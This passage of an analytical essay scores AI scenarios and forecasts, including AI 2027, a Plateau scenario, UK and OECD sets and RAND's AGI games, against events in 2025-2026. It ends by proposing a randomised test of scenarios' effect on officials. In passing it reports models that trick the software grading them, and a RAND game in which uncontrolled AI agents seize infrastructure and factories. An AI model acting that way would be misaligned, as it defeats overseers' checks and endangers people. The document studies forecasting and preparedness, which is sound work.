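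The individual results varied a great deal:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by the middle of the year (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

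The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so counting all 15 equally gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each subject first and reported the lower figure this gave. They were less strict about METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete. That measure grew at 104% of the speed in a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at 66% of the speed on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer figure.

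The AI Futures Project also found most of the story's descriptions on schedule, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations and then fail at ordinary tasks. It admits that some of these were easy to get right, since the passage on how companies train their models was already true when the story came out.

The story, published in April 2025, described a "takeoff" from AI that does all of a company's coding to superintelligence. It lasted from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo made these dates up to a year later because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

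Progress in AI then caught up with the scenario. The table shows the authors' later estimates, along with Kokotajlo's midpoint for when an "automated coder" will arrive, the stage at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August figures from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

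| Date of estimate (2026) | Real speed compared with the story | Kokotajlo's midpoint for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| February | about 65% | 2029 |
| April | – | mid-2028 |
| July | about 75% | – |
| August | 70–90% | November 2027 |

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The estimate concerns one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the past speed. Near the bottom of that range,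 reality would probably be behind the scenario again.

The story was too fast in 2025 and may be roughly on time at the end of 2026, which is a good result for a single scenario written 20 months ago. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought 2027 the most likely single year for very capable AI, but the midpoint of their estimates was somewhat later. The two differ when AI could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. In August, Kokotajlo's midpoint for an automated coder was November 2027. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027, ten months before the midpoint, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, 29 months after it. Someone who writes a story around the most likely year should therefore expect events to happen a little later than in the story.

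The part of AI 2027 that made it famous, the loss of control and the choice between racing and slowing down, is set in late 2027 and afterwards, so none of this tests it. Correct figures for revenue and software tests are some reason to trust the scenario on how fast AI will progress, but hardly any reason to trust it on what very capable AI would want.

### Scenarios in which AI disappoints

The Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, *Plateau*, has been much less accurate. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes models that still "fumble basic reasoning tasks" in 2026. Companies have used up the good text on the internet, the models learn to trick the software that marks their work, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has flattened.

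Models in December 2026 still make silly mistakes, so that phrase alone can't be marked wrong, but the flattening didn't happen. The writer Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that four things would keep improving AI until 2028: training on more data, learning by trial and error, more time to think, and better software for running agents. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four are still working. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, which is inconsistent with an investment drought.

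*Plateau* was right about some smaller things. Its writers expected specialised agents to catch on before general ones, and coding agents to be routine in software teams by mid-2026. They also thought businesses would need years to build AI into complicated work, and Todd finds no large effect on economic growth or employment so far. That combination, very fast progress in an economy that looks fairly ordinary, is awkward for the Centre's set. The set sorts futures mainly by speed and concentration, so a reader has no obvious place to put a technology that improves much faster than the economy changes. (The ministry's grid had a similar fault.)

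The British government's 2023 scenarios look ahead to 2030, so most of them can't be judged yet. The exception is "AI Disappoints", in which the best systems of 2030 are only a little better than those of 2023, because AI has already improved more than that. At the other end of the set, in "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company launches a system that appears to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls at roughly the level of late 2025 remained possible for only a few months.

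### What a miss says about a set

At most one of five mutually exclusive scenarios can come true, so *Plateau* being wrong doesn't count against the Centre's set. A set fails if the real world ends up far from every scenario in it, or if the closest scenario is one its makers told people not to worry about. The Centre's set passes this test so far, because AI improves faster in its other four scenarios, and the world of 2026 looks more like the start of those than like *Plateau*.

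This test is easy to pass, though, because anyone can cover the range of possible outcomes by writing one scenario with very fast progress and one with very slow progress. Scenario writers deserve credit only if the outcome would have surprised well-informed people at the time, as this one would have in July 2025.

Readers also had to revise their probabilities after the miss. Suppose an official gave *Plateau* a 20% chance in 2025, and thought that a FrontierMath score above 90% by late 2026 had a 2% chance if *Plateau* was right and 30% otherwise. When the score came in, the official should have lowered the probability of *Plateau* to 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.24), or under 2%. Giving all five scenarios equal time in December 2026 would be a poor use of the set.

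### Forecasters were slower still

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI specialists did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which he joined in August 2025.

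| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
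| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | solution published in September 2026 |

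Todd gave a 7% chance of the mathematics result by the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off". He also calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, although even it underestimated AI revenue. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

This comparison unfairly favors scenarios over forecasts. A forecast is usually a single number near the middle of what someone expects, while a scenario set includes extreme cases, and those covered the fast path. It would be fairer to compare scenario sets with forecasters' ranges. The outcomes fell inside Todd's ranges on three of five questions and far above them on the other two. Most scenario sets give no ranges for measures like these, so nobody can say how often they would have contained the outcome.

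Todd's explanation of the errors is a better argument for scenarios than the scores are. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether that would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a measure doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four on the new one. After two years it has grown 8-fold or 64-fold. A forecaster who assumes a doubling every six months expects 16-fold growth, which is wrong in both cases. A planner who writes one story for each trend at least prepares for both outcomes. A forecaster can get the same benefit without stories by giving each trend a probability, so the benefit comes from keeping the trends separate.

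The claim that everyone underestimated AI progress also holds for some questions and not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that it describes as a way to track something like the *AI 2027* view of the world. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Higher forecasts on every question would have been more accurate for revenue and less accurate for SWE-bench Verified.

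### What RAND's players did

RAND instead uses scenarios by bringing people together and having them make decisions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of sessions. Girven, who helps run them, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, so it would be unfair to judge the games by whether the crises happen.

The best-documented exercises are four games from 2025, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Players spent two hours in the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and needed no preparation. In the first round, an unknown attacker has taken over driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, investigators blame AI agents that no one controls, which have spread around the world and begun seizing factories.

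The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move on Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI out of control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. No government could do all three, so the players asked for better ways of tracing an attack. They also looked for robust options, meaning measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. This search for robust options is probably the most useful thing the games produced.

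Of the 50 players in the games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in a single game, and another game had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The conclusions therefore mostly reflect what people who study AI policy think officials should want.

In six other games, players heard that China had begun a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company said it had built AGI and wanted government help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice reflected their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding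 with China. Because the same scenario led players to opposite advice, a government that wants a single answer from such a game will get one that reflects what its players already believe.

The largest collection, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Its main conclusion is that AGI could disrupt the economy faster than the government could respond with any tool it now has. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs. But RAND had written the disruption into the scenario, and people placed in an economic crisis will naturally find that they need better tools to handle it. Their agreement helps show which tools the government lacks, but it isn't evidence that the crisis will happen.

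### Whether anyone changed a plan

The 2025 report on the four cyberattack games describes no before-and-after questionnaire, comparison group or later contact with the players. Analysts watched, took notes, made small changes to the scenario between games and chose the main issues afterwards. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes further games, about AI and biological threats, which again ended in lists of things the government should be able to do, such as spotting outbreaks early.

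The evidence for an older game, *Intelligence Rising*, is similarly limited. Its players act out an international race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions held over four years and identified points where they believed the game had shown players how complicated governing AI is. They had run the sessions themselves, and their evidence was what they had observed.

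Evidence that officials changed a plan because of an AI scenario is very hard to find. Vice-President Vance's remark that he had read *AI 2027* shows that it reached the White House, but not that it changed anything there. A later policy that matched a list from one of RAND's games would also be weak evidence, because several players had worked as policymakers and may have brought the ideas with them. Better evidence would be a contingency plan or budget request that cites a game, or players who can say a year later what they did differently and produce a memo that shows it.

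Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have long underused forecasts and rarely plan with them unless senior people direct it. That is a reason to expect scenario exercises to have little effect. People who accept an invitation to a two-hour game can easily enjoy it without using it in their work afterwards.

### Whether anyone became a better judge

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test in which officials or executives read AI scenarios and researchers later compared the readers' estimates with events. The nearest evidence is from Sarma and colleagues, who report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the dates experts give by 10 to 15 years. So a vivid story can probably shift estimates too, but the shift would not show that they had become more accurate.

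The people who wrote *AI 2027* have used it longest, with mixed results. Every few months they checked whether the world was ahead of the story or behind it, a good habit that few scenario writers have. But their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, until Kokotajlo's was close to the story's. Each move had reasons. In April, for example, he cut the length of task that an automated coder must manage from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. The pattern still looks a little like that of the students in Turkey who followed the last point on the graph. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to the jump that Lifland and colleagues described in November. The three people who updated the model in August also disagreed widely. Their midpoints for an automated coder were November 2027,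 January 2029 and January 2030, so knowing the same scenario in detail hadn't led them to agree.

A test with decision-makers would be easier to run for AI than for most subjects, because so many questions resolve within a year. It could work like this:

1. Recruit officials who make decisions that depend on AI, and ask each for probabilities on about 40 questions that will resolve within 12 months. Include measures that might disappoint as well as ones that might soar.
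2. Assign them at random to read a plain briefing, one detailed scenario, or a set of four, all containing the same facts. Half of those who get a single scenario should read a fast one and half a slow one.
3. Ask the same questions again straight afterwards and three months later, along with a real decision from their own department.
4. Score the estimates when the answers are in, and check whether the department's plans changed.

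The split between fast and slow stories matters most because, if AI advances quickly, people who read a fast story will seem to have good judgement whether or not the story improved it. In 2025, a reader of *AI 2027* who raised every estimate would have become more accurate on revenue and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. If readers of the set forecast better than the briefing group both where AI advanced quickly and where it lagged, scenarios improve judgement. If they do better only where it advanced quickly, the stories have just raised their estimates. If their estimates are no better but they consider more options, scenarios are worth using for planning but not for forecasting.

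The main obstacle to a test is recruiting enough people. In the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues ran, scenario training lowered the average error in a question's first week by 0.03. If officials' average scores typically differ from one another by 0.15, a test would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Adjusting for participants' first set of answers could cut that to around 200 per group, or 600 across three groups, provided those answers predict later accuracy well. RAND's 26 economic games, with about 12 players each, would have supplied about half of those 600 people. Beyond the participants, the test would need only a questionnaire and a way to assign people to groups at random when they arrive.
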